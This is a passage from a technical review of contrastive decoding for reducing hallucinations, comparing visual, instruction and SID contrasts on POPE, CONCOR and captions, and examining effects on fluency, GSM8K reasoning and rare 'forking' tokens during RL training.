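| SID, β = 0.2 | 51.5 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| Threshold alone, β = 0.1 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the threshold alone lowered the error rate by four points, and adding visual contrast raised it again by almost as much. Greedy decoding had the lowest error rate in every column. On the two newer models, the threshold alone beat both contrasts, even when the contrasts used the stricter β.

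The exception is SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did slightly better than the threshold alone. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates, but with 500 captions, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about four points, so SID's advantage could be due to chance. The 3.8-point difference between visual contrast and the threshold on the same model could also be due to chance, but the same pattern appears in the other two models.

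Bendre and colleagues say that the threshold drives sampling towards greedy decoding. This is true but overstated for the usual β of 0.1, which still leaves many choices open over a long answer. They measured how much vocabulary two answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, similarity to the greedy answer was 0.34 with no threshold, 0.41 at β = 0.1, 0.58 at 0.8 and 0.97 at 1. They stress that at 0.1 the answers already resemble greedy ones more than they resemble ordinary samples, but this was also true with no threshold. On LLaVA-Bench, which scores open-ended answers about images, the threshold raised this model's score only from 56.1 to 56.7, while greedy decoding reached 62.1.

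They then tested whether the gap between the expert's and amateur's logits matters by replacing it with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They added these numbers to the expert's logits and kept the threshold. With the random numbers, 51.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions named an absent object, compared with 57.2 per cent with the visual contrast. For SID, the figures were 51.5 per cent with random numbers and 51.8 per cent with the real contrast.

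Random numbers contain no information about the photograph, so they should not beat the threshold alone, which scored 53.4. The two-point difference is probably due to chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much such scores can vary. If it is chance, SID, noise and the threshold alone all performed about equally well here, and visual contrast did worse.

The third control concerns POPE, where the contrast adds a single number to the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No". If that number contains information about the image, it has to vary between questions in a way that improves the answers. Bendre and colleagues replaced it with one constant for all 9,000 COCO questions.

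| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE | Real contrast | Its own average as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Instruction contrast | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49 per cent and the best constant, +0.84, scored 86.86. That constant was chosen on the same questions it was scored on, which inflates its score, though a single number can't overfit 9,000 questions by much. The last column is stronger evidence because nobody tuned those constants for accuracy. Removing all the variation between questions improved two of the methods and lowered the third's score by about a tenth of a point.

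### Does the contrast distinguish present from absent objects?

A constant could also perform better if the contrast contained some information, but too little to matter. To check this, Bendre and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and measured how far each contrast moved the answer.

| Contrast | Average shift towards "Yes", object absent | Average shift towards "Yes", object present | Wrong answers pushed further towards "Yes" | Selectivity |
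|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.523 |
| Instruction | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.639 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.691 |

Selectivity is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" gets less of a push than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means the method doesn't distinguish between them. Visual contrast's selectivity can't be distinguished from 0.5. An artificial shift designed to suppress only the wrong answers scored about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective correction.

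The amateurs may retain too much information for the subtraction to be selective. From layer 8 onwards, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could detect whether the object was present. It remained fairly accurate when the model ran on the noised image, and almost perfect with the misleading instruction. Subtracting the amateur from the expert largely cancels the information that both represent.

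Bendre and colleagues conclude that no method separates hallucinations from correct answers. This is fair for visual contrast. Instruction contrast moves the two groups apart by only 0.11 logits, while the typical answer is 3.16 logits from changing. But SID pushed correct answers 1.5 logits further than wrong ones, which is not negligible. SID fails on POPE because it pushes both groups in the same direction.

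### CONCOR's opposite result

Chen and colleagues, who built the CONCOR benchmark, measured the contrast before any threshold was applied. In their main test, the model receives a photograph and must pick the one visible object from five options, labeled A to E. Their margin is the expert-amateur gap for the present object minus the average gap for the absent ones, so it is positive when the contrast favors the object in the picture. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 photographs. AvisC's amateur receives only the most attended parts of the image.

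| Method | Average margin | Contrast favors the present object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrast | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrast | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Visual contrast favored an absent object more often than the present one, and accuracy fell. The other three methods raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Tripling α helped instruction contrast and AvisC, which nearly always push in the right direction, and hurt visual contrast and SID. SID makes larger corrections than instruction contrast but less reliable ones. It turned 288 wrong answers into right ones and 81 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 135 and 8 for instruction contrast.

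The threshold can't explain these gains. The margin doesn't involve it. In a smaller test on 200 photographs with the threshold off, accuracy still rose from 70.0 per cent to 72.0 with instruction contrast, 76.5 with SID and 80.5 with AvisC.

SID and AvisC raised accuracy in all eight combinations of four models and two question formats. Visual contrast never raised it. The effect of instruction contrast depended on the model. On the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, instruction contrast favored the present object on only 5.6 per cent of the single-answer questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent.

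A positive margin doesn't guarantee a better answer, because it compares the present object with the average of the absent ones, not the strongest one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, visual contrast favored the present object on 60.8 per cent of questions, yet accuracy dropped by two points.

The bigger weakness is that the baseline is sampling, with no row for greedy decoding. A contrast can make sampling greedier even without a threshold. Suppose the expert puts the right option 1.0 logit above its only rival and the amateur puts it 0.5 above. At α = 1 the lead grows to 1.5, and the chance of sampling the right option rises from 73 to 82 per cent. Greedy decoding would have picked that option anyway. The contrast therefore improves on the sampling baseline by strengthening a preference that was already correct, without correcting an error.

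Chen and colleagues' own POPE results suggest that this matters. With sampling, the model scored between 82.9 and 84.7 per cent on the 9,000 COCO questions using the four contrasts, and 83.1 per cent without a contrast. In both of the other studies, the same model scored about 85.5 per cent with greedy decoding. AvisC looks best in the detailed results, since the model recognized more of the present objects and wrongly affirmed fewer of the absent ones, but removing the randomness from sampling could also produce that pattern.

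### Where the studies part

The evidence on visual contrast is largely settled. It pushes answers towards "Yes" on POPE, doesn't reduce errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and makes the model slightly worse at choosing between objects. Studies still disagree about SID and instruction contrast, partly because they test the model on different tasks.

On POPE, the model chooses between "Yes" and "No", so a contrast that pushes every object towards "Yes" produces false positives even if it pushes present objects harder. In a five-way choice, the objects compete with each other, so a push they all share cancels out and only the difference affects the result. SID's shifts of +3.11 for present objects and +1.61 for absent ones are bad for POPE, but a difference in that direction helps on CONCOR.

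The same distinction affects how to read Bendre and colleagues' caption data. They counted how often the contrast raised or lowered object names among the ten leading candidates at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, most present and most absent objects moved in the same direction, which they take as a sign that the contrast doesn't distinguish between them. But raising two candidates by different amounts still changes their relative probability, so the average changes are more informative than the directions.

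| Average adjustment (present / absent objects) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 0.06 / 0.02 | −0.33 / −0.25 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Instruction contrast | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| SID | 0.51 / −0.19 | 0.57 / 0.23 | 1.08 / 0.43 |

SID favored present objects in all three models, as it did in CONCOR. The averages pool candidates from different steps, so they don't show how often a present object gained relative to an absent one at the same step. Still, they fit Chen and colleagues' account of SID better than they fit the conclusion that the adjustment carries no information.

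That signal didn't produce better captions. SID was no better than noise on LLaVA-1.5-7B and worse than the threshold alone on the other two models, and it increased errors in Yin and colleagues' greedy test. The contrast has many more chances to do harm in a caption than in CONCOR, which measures a single choice under a fixed prompt. In a caption, the contrast acts on every word, and the earlier prefix experiment suggests that changes to other words can lead to later object errors.

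The results for instruction contrast are harder to reconcile. In the caption data it hardly distinguishes present from absent objects, yet in CONCOR it favors the present one 93.6 per cent of the time. Telling the amateur it is "confused" may make it worse at matching objects to option letters. Subtracting the amateur would then strengthen the expert's preference for the right letter but have little effect on captions, which have no option letters. Nobody has tested this. The Yin results can't help much, because those for instruction contrast suspiciously match those for the threshold alone.

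### A test that would decide

The quickest check would be to add greedy decoding results for CONCOR. This needs no new method, because the benchmark already extracts the raw logits of both predictions. One would compare the option with the highest expert logit to the option with the highest contrastive score, and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If SID and AvisC kept most of their gains of 10 to 12 points, their contrasts would be correcting the model's ranking. If the gains disappeared, they would have come from sharper sampling.

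The same methods would then need to caption the same photographs under greedy decoding, with and without the contrast, and under sampling with four settings: neither device, the threshold alone, the contrast alone and both. Replacing the contrast with matched noise would show whether its content matters, and lowering the sampling temperature would show how much sharpening alone achieves. The results would need confidence intervals, since several of the caption results above differ by less than two points. AvisC should be included because neither Yin's nor Bendre's team tested it, and it has the strongest margins in CONCOR.

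All of these models are open and small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Bendre and colleagues analyze selectivity only in LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, and they leave open whether the result holds for larger models.

### Text-only evidence

Some text-only studies avoid the main confound by comparing against greedy decoding. Huang and Chen's masked-prompt method helped under sampling but hardly at all without it, much as visual contrast did on POPE. The specially trained amateur model from Sheng's team, however, raised Llama 2's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA well above its score with greedy decoding. That test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, so the improvement can't come from less random sampling.

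Sheng's team also ran something close to a noise control, in which they trained the amateur with random shifts, and almost all of the improvement disappeared. In Bendre and colleagues' captions, random numbers did at least as well as the real subtraction. The controls are not equivalent, because the first randomizes how the amateur learns and the second replaces its output. Still, Sheng's text result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the content of the contrast never matters.

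Sui's team compared greedy decoding with contrasts that withhold a document from the amateur model, and the results don't support subtraction. The fixed contrast did worse than greedy decoding. The evidence-based weights did better, but they only blend the predictions made with and without the document rather than subtracting one from the other.

In text-only tests, the equivalent of the push towards "Yes" is a push towards refusal. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA-65B with a much smaller model, the truth score rose by about as much as the refusal rate. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, warns that a weakened prediction may have lost ordinary language competence along with the unwanted bias, and that the subtraction then amplifies that difference too. For example, the weakened prediction could have lost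 the ability to follow an instruction about when to refuse. A test equivalent to the constant-shift control would add a fixed bonus to the first token of "I have no comment" and check whether the truth score rises as much as it does with the contrast.

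## Effects on fluency and multi-step reasoning

A rule that removes a false name can still make the text worse. It can damage grammar and flow, or make a passage repeat itself or drift off topic. It can also break a chain of reasoning, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. When someone samples many solutions to the same problem, it can lower the chance that at least one is right. These effects need separate tests because a rule can reduce one problem while worsening another. For example, greedy decoding keeps older models on topic partly by making them repeat themselves.

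### Sentences and passages

Li and colleagues showed crowd workers two continuations of the same 32-word opening, one from contrastive decoding and one from nucleus truncation at p = 0.95. The workers chose which was more fluent (grammatical, with a natural flow) and which was more coherent (on topic), or called the two similar. On average, they chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus truncation for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The table gives the percentage of choices for each method.

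| Text and model | Coherence: contrastive / nucleus | Fluency: contrastive / nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 71.4 / 20.2 | 54.8 / 36.9 |
| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 55.6 / 24.2 | 41.9 / 38.4 |
| News, GPT-2 XL | 70.8 / 25.0 | 58.3 / 29.7 |
| News, OPT-13B | 58.5 / 19.5 | 51.8 / 35.9 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 63.6 / 31.8 | 40.4 / 49.0 |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 61.6 / 28.3 | 44.9 / 25.8 |

In these tests, contrastive decoding improved coherence and left fluency about the same. Its advantage in coherence is large in every row, while its advantage in fluency is smaller and becomes a loss for GPT-2 XL's stories. Only one of the six fluency results passed a strict significance test that compares the votes for contrastive decoding with all the other votes combined.

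Some of the improvement could have come from contrastive decoding's search, which kept five partial texts at a time and looked for the best-scoring one, while nucleus truncation drew tokens at random. Li and colleagues checked this by sampling from the contrastive scores instead of searching. On Wikipedia text, an automatic measure of how closely GPT-2 XL's continuation matched the opening was 0.69 with search, 0.68 with sampling and 0.57 with nucleus truncation. The search therefore made little difference to this measure. However, both contrastive versions used the adaptive plausibility threshold, and the researchers did not test the threshold without the contrast.

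Coherent text can still be false. One prompt describes the 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game for Sega's 8-bit consoles. The text generated with nucleus truncation drifted into an email and a message to a singer. The text generated with contrastive decoding stayed on the game but wrongly described it as a 1992 expansion pack for Sonic CD, which Sega did not release until 1993.

The benefit may also be limited to open-ended writing. When Li and colleagues used a small summarization model as the amateur for a larger one, the summaries scored worse than those from ordinary beam search. They explain that both models' most probable summaries are already good, so the subtraction has no shared fault to remove.

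Chuang and colleagues thought DoLa might make text ungrammatical, because it subtracts the predictions of early layers, which handle much of the grammar. They did not observe this. DoLa did produce repetitive loops, mainly in long chains of reasoning, so they penalized repeated tokens. The penalty improved DoLa's results on StrategyQA and GSM8K but worsened those of ordinary decoding. It may do harm when the model isn't looping because a calculation has to reuse the same numbers and names.

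The DoLa paper also reports GPT-4's ratings of answers to 80 questions, judged on grammar and cohesion but not factual accuracy. With DoLa, the ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 10 for the three smaller LLaMA models and barely changed for the largest (8.04 without DoLa and 8.01 with it). The models sampled all answers at a temperature of 0.7, but only DoLa excluded tokens below a probability threshold, so less random sampling could explain the higher ratings.

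The best layers for DoLa to use as the amateur depended on the length of the text. For LLaMA-65B, layers 60 to 79 worked best for the short answers of TruthfulQA, while layers 0 to 19 worked best for reasoning and long factual passages. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers suit key facts and the lower ones suit text with many tokens that need no correction. A long answer that depends on one name contains both a key fact and many such tokens, but DoLa uses the same block of layers for the whole answer.

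*Beyond Logits*, a later paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, makes a stronger claim about models that read images. It argues that changing the logits fundamentally damages coherence, and that contrastive methods compensate with restrictive penalties unrelated to hallucination. It proposes moving part of the contrast into the attention mechanism, where the model weighs different parts of its input. According to the paper, combining this approach with existing methods such as visual contrastive decoding produces more coherent text with fewer hallucinations.

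DoLa's repetition penalty fits this criticism, but "fundamentally" seems too strong. In Min and colleagues' length comparison, M3ID's growing correction ruined long descriptions, but visual contrastive decoding left their quality about the same. The damage seems to depend on how strong the correction is and how long it continues.

### Two opposite results on school arithmetic

An error does more harm in a chain of reasoning than in a story, because later steps build on earlier ones. In 2023, two groups tested contrastive decoding on GSM8K with the same family of models and reached opposite conclusions. Chuang and colleagues, who used LLaMA-7B as the amateur, found that the method made larger models worse. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

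| Decoding | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.8 | 16.7 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| Contrast with LLaMA-7B | – | 9.1 | 28.4 | 44.0 |
| DoLa | 10.5 | 18.0 | 35.5 | 54.0 |

According to the DoLa paper, contrastive decoding loses accuracy because the 7B amateur model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions removes some of the larger model's reasoning. DoLa instead subtracts the predictions of a low layer, which can't reason. Its gains on GSM8K are small for a test of 1,319 problems, where a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of almost three points. It also lowered the score of MPT-7B, a model from another family, from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent.

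O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model trained on the same data as the LLaMA models. With contrastive decoding, LLaMA-13B's score rose from 17.4 to 22.7 per cent, LLaMA-33B's from 35.3 to 43.1 and LLaMA-65B's from 51.0 to 56.8. These gains are too large to dismiss as chance. Both the baseline and the contrastive runs used greedy decoding, so the gains must have come from the subtraction improving the ranking of tokens rather than from the threshold.

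The amateur's ability explains part of the disagreement, and the contrast strength α probably explains much of the rest. Chuang and colleagues ranked candidates only by the gap between expert and amateur. O'Brien and Lewis used the rule with a contrast strength, and they point out that this rule approaches ranking by the gap alone as α grows without limit. The table shows both groups' results for LLaMA-65B.

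| Amateur | Contrast strength α | GSM8K, LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None (O'Brien and Lewis) | 0 | 51.0% |
| 1.5B model | 0.25 | 57.7% |
| 1.5B model | 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 1.5B model | 1 | 44.6% |
| 7B model, 10% of the way through training | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| 7B model, 23% of the way through training | 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 7B model, fully trained | 0.5 | 49.9% |
| None (Chuang and colleagues) | 0 | 51.2% |
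| LLaMA-7B | Gap alone | 44.0% |
| 1.3B model | Gap alone | 46.4% |

With a fully trained 7B amateur, O'Brien and Lewis lost only about one point, while Chuang and colleagues lost seven. The 65B model still lost almost five points when Chuang and colleagues used a 1.3B amateur, so choosing a small amateur is not enough to prevent the loss. Their 1.3B model was a cut-down version of another model, so its errors may also have matched LLaMA's less closely, but O'Brien and Lewis's own 1.5B amateur helped at an α of 0.5 and hurt when α rose to 1.

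Suppose the correct result of a reasoning step is "40". The expert gives "40" a probability of 60 per cent and "45" a probability of 20 per cent, while the amateur gives them 70 and 5 per cent. Both candidates pass a threshold of 0.1, and the log ratio of expert to amateur is −0.15 for "40" and 1.39 for "45". The correct result stays ahead at α = 0.5, but "45" overtakes it once α exceeds about 0.71, so a strong contrast can produce a wrong result even when both models give the correct one the higher probability.

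The partly trained amateurs show that size is only a proxy for ability. Of the three 7B amateurs, the two from early in training helped and the fully trained one did not. O'Brien and Lewis interpret the subtraction as an extra step of training. The early and final models differ in what training taught last, and adding a multiple of that difference pushes the prediction further in the same direction. This works only if the amateur has not yet learned the skill the problem needs.

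### What improved and what got worse

O'Brien and Lewis read 100 of LLaMA-65B's solutions under each method and sorted the errors by hand.

| Main cause of the error | Greedy decoding | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| All errors | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that the contrast makes arithmetic worse but reasoning better. The counts differ by only one to four problems, so they can't support this on their own. A separate test of bare multiplications and subtractions is consistent with worse arithmetic, since LLaMA-65B's score fell from 58.4 to 57.6 per cent. That is at least good evidence that the benefit on GSM8K does not come from better calculation.

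The contrast also reduced copying from the question. In a comparison of 26,000 sampled solutions, overlap with the prompt fell, while length and adherence to the required format stayed about the same. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that copying adds no information to a solution. Even a weak amateur model predicts copied tokens well, so the subtraction penalizes them wherever several candidates pass the threshold. This should help when the model is restating the question instead of solving it, but it could hurt when the next step needs a number from the question.

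The results on factual recall are more worrying, because the method is meant to reduce falsehoods. With the same settings, LLaMA-65B's score fell from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 per cent on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. The TriviaQA answer key rejected many correct answers, but O'Brien and Lewis checked samples by hand and estimated that a gap of about two points would remain after correcting for this. An amateur model that improves reasoning can therefore make recall worse, perhaps because a 1.5B model reasons poorly but can recall many common facts.

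The gains did not extend to all reasoning tasks either. On GSM8K, the contrast gave no consistent improvement when the models did not write out their steps. On MATH, a harder benchmark, LLaMA-65B's score dropped from 10.6 to 10.3 per cent. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that if the expert can barely do a task, it has no advantage over the amateur for the subtraction to amplify. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the three smaller models lost two to four points.

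These results come from untuned models from 2023, the best of which solved about half of a set of school problems. O'Brien and Lewis say larger, tuned models need further study. Models trained since then to reason at length write thousands of tokens before they answer, and often stop to question or restart a solution. Any harm at those points would matter more than it did in a GSM8K answer of a few sentences.

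### Forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for these turning points in Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They had it solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and recorded over a million tokens. For each position $t$ they calculated the entropy of the prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of candidate $j$ at that position. The entropy is zero if the model is certain. At about half the positions it was below 0.01, so the model had practically no choice to make. At only a fifth of them was it above 0.672, about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

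The researchers call the tokens in this top fifth forking tokens, because different choices there tend to lead the reasoning down different paths. The words with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", as well as words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions are among the tokens with the lowest. Entropy is measured at each position, so "because" can be a forking token in one sentence and predictable in another.

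To test whether forks matter, the researchers changed the temperature during generation, with no further training. They used one temperature at the forks, where the entropy was above 0.672, and another elsewhere. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

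Part of this difference follows from how the positions were divided. Lowering the temperature has almost no effect where the model is already certain, and raising it everywhere except at the forks affects four times as many tokens as raising it only at the forks. The improvement from a higher temperature at the forks doesn't have this weakness, and it is the best evidence in the experiment that the model benefits from sampling from a wider range of tokens at these points.

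The words where reasoning can fork include both function words and content words. "Because", "since" and "unless" are conjunctions, a closed class, while the verbs "suppose" and "assume" and the adverbs "however" and "thus" belong to open classes. None of them names an object or a date, so a rule that checks only for wrong names would treat them all as safe. But if the model writes "thus" where it should have written "unless", every later name and number may follow correctly from that mistake.

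Leaving connectives alone is still better than letting a rule alter them freely, as if they were filler. Summary-guided decoding, for example, corrects only nouns, names, adjectives and numerals. It therefore doesn't directly interfere with most tokens where the reasoning can branch, but it also can't correct a bad choice at those tokens.

Contrastive decoding applies the same formula at every position but has more influence at forks. Two candidates can both pass a threshold of 0.1 only if the entropy is at least about 0.30, as when their probabilities are 91 and 9 per cent. The contrast therefore could not change anything at the half of positions where Qwen3-8B's entropy was below 0.01, and its changes would be limited to less certain positions, which include the forks. This may be how it helped LLaMA omit fewer steps, if the small amateur favored the more superficial continuation at such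 points. A different amateur could have the opposite effect, and the image-biased contrast used by Zhu, Ji and colleagues was much less reliable for function words than for content words.

The threshold can also remove every alternative at a fork before the contrast is applied. Suppose "So" has a probability of 80 per cent and ten alternatives, including "But" and "Wait", have 2 per cent each. The entropy is 0.96, well above the researchers' cut-off for a fork. But at β = 0.1 a candidate needs a probability of at least 8 per cent, so only "So" remains. The threshold therefore reduces the alternatives' combined chance of being sampled from 20 per cent to zero.

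Some newer methods also treat a change of direction as a warning sign. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of its probability and its similarity to the text so far, with more weight on similarity. It discards candidates that score below 0.4, then groups the remaining tokens into segments and lowers a segment's score if its meaning shifts abruptly. Such a shift may be a hallucination, but it may also occur because the model is starting to correct an earlier mistake.

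The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 28.3 to 51.0 on seven question sets. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the score was 34.6. The questions mostly have short answers based on a given text, so a model seldom needs to abandon a line of argument. Besides discarding tokens, the method changes the prompt, regenerates weak passages and can decline to answer. These figures therefore don't show how discarding tokens affects long reasoning.

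### Rare tokens during training

Wang and colleagues also studied forking tokens during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and updates make the tokens of successful solutions more probable and those of failed ones less probable. The researchers applied these updates only to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B then averaged 70.7 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6 when trained on all tokens, and Qwen3-14B averaged 64.4 compared with 61.4. Qwen3-8B gained only half a point. Training the 8B model on the other four fifths made it substantially worse.

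This result shows where a model learns most from feedback, but it does not show that a decoding rule should make forking tokens more probable, because after training there is no checker to identify which path succeeded.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute the focus on entropy. They argue that training stalls because it gradually eliminates improbable but useful tokens, which they call "reasoning sparks". Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" can open a new line of reasoning, but many of the solutions that contain them fail, so training keeps lowering the probability of these words. The tokens that survive are mostly habitual uses of "wait", to which the model already gave a high probability.

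In Huang and colleagues' Qwen3-14B data, the 1 per cent of tokens with the lowest probability included many such words, while the 1 per cent with the highest entropy were mostly terms like "sqrt" and "times" or formatting symbols. This seems to contradict the lists from Qwen3-8B, but the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each frequent word in a finished reasoning model, while Huang and colleagues took the extreme 1 per cent of tokens at the first step of training a base model.

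A low-probability token can also occur at a position with low entropy. If one token has a probability of 97 per cent and "Wait" has 3 per cent, the entropy is only 0.13 nats, far too low for the position to count as a fork, yet choosing "Wait" could change the whole solution.

Most improbable tokens are not sparks, so the method needs a way to recognize noise. Huang and colleagues use a rule like min-p with a much lower threshold, treating a token as noise if its probability is at most 0.02 times that of the top token. They protect a token from being suppressed further if it is among the least probable 1 per cent in the batch (0.5 per cent for the larger model), is not noise, and occurred in an unsuccessful solution. They do this with a penalty that grows steeply as the model's probability for any non-noise candidate approaches zero.

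The justification for using a threshold is that, among candidates with a probability below 10 per cent, exploratory words such as "wait" and "perhaps" had a higher average probability throughout training than irrelevant ones such as "cost" and "fine". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. They also chose the word lists themselves, and a word that is irrelevant in one problem can be needed in another, as "cost" is in a question about prices.

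Without the filter in training, however, performance collapsed and entropy exploded. A fixed cut-off did better than standard training but worse than the relative cut-off. A general entropy bonus, which raises the probability of both sparks and noise, was also harmful. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when training used fresh solutions for every update.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
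|---|---|---|
| Standard (GRPO) | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| With an entropy bonus | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| Highest-entropy fifth of tokens only | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Protecting low-probability tokens | 52.5% | 60.2% |

In these runs, updating only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens hardly helped Qwen3-14B, although Wang and colleagues had reported a three-point gain. The two groups used different training recipes, and Huang and colleagues allowed solutions of at most 8,192 tokens instead of 20,480, so this isn't an exact replication. When Huang and colleagues reused each batch of solutions for several updates, other methods did slightly better than theirs on both models. The table uses each method's best score during training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate.

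The cut-off of 0.02 does not transfer directly to generation, but it suggests that the usual β of 0.1 may be too strict. In the example with "Wait" at 3 per cent, the training filter keeps the word as a possible spark, while β = 0.1 removes it. During training, a checker can test whether such a word led to a correct answer. There may be no checker when a model answers a single question, so it may be better to remove a word that usually leads to failure.

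### One attempt and many

The effect of losing rare tokens depends on how the sampled solutions are used. O'Brien and Lewis sampled 20 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer. With this method, contrastive decoding raised LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K from 68.0 to 74.0 per cent.

They also tested the threshold without the contrast. As they expected, it helped with one sample per problem, but the benefit disappeared as the number of samples grew, while the full method kept its advantage. Majority voting already corrects for occasional bad draws, so a threshold that prevents them adds little. This test doesn't rule out that sharper sampling added to the contrast's advantage, but sharper sampling can't explain their results with greedy decoding, which involves no sampling.

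A majority vote is still different from the chance that at least one attempt is right. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a suppression rule makes an easy problem easier but removes the only route to a hard one. That loss could matter even if the model had only a small probability $p$ of solving the hard problem on each attempt, because someone could make many attempts and use a reliable check, such as a program that tests code, to recognize a success.

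| | Chance per attempt: easy / hard | Average accuracy, one attempt | Average chance of at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 60% / 5% | 32.5% | 96% |
| With the rule | 90% / 0% | 45.0% | 50% |

The rule looks like an improvement if we measure only single attempts. A majority vote would also hide the loss, because a right answer that appears in 5 per cent of the solutions would normally lose the vote anyway. The gains that O'Brien and Lewis report are therefore compatible with such a loss. The same applies to the training studies. Wang and colleagues generated 16 solutions to every problem, and Huang and colleagues did so for the AIME, but both report average accuracy, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

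Wang and Zhou searched through lower-ranked first tokens and found that some right answers began with a token greedy decoding would never have chosen, which makes such a loss plausible. A long chain of reasoning may allow the model to recover. If the threshold removes "Wait" at one point, the model may still produce it a sentence later, when it is more probable, and reconsider then. The loss is permanent only if "Wait" stays below the threshold at every point where it could still lead the model to correct the solution.
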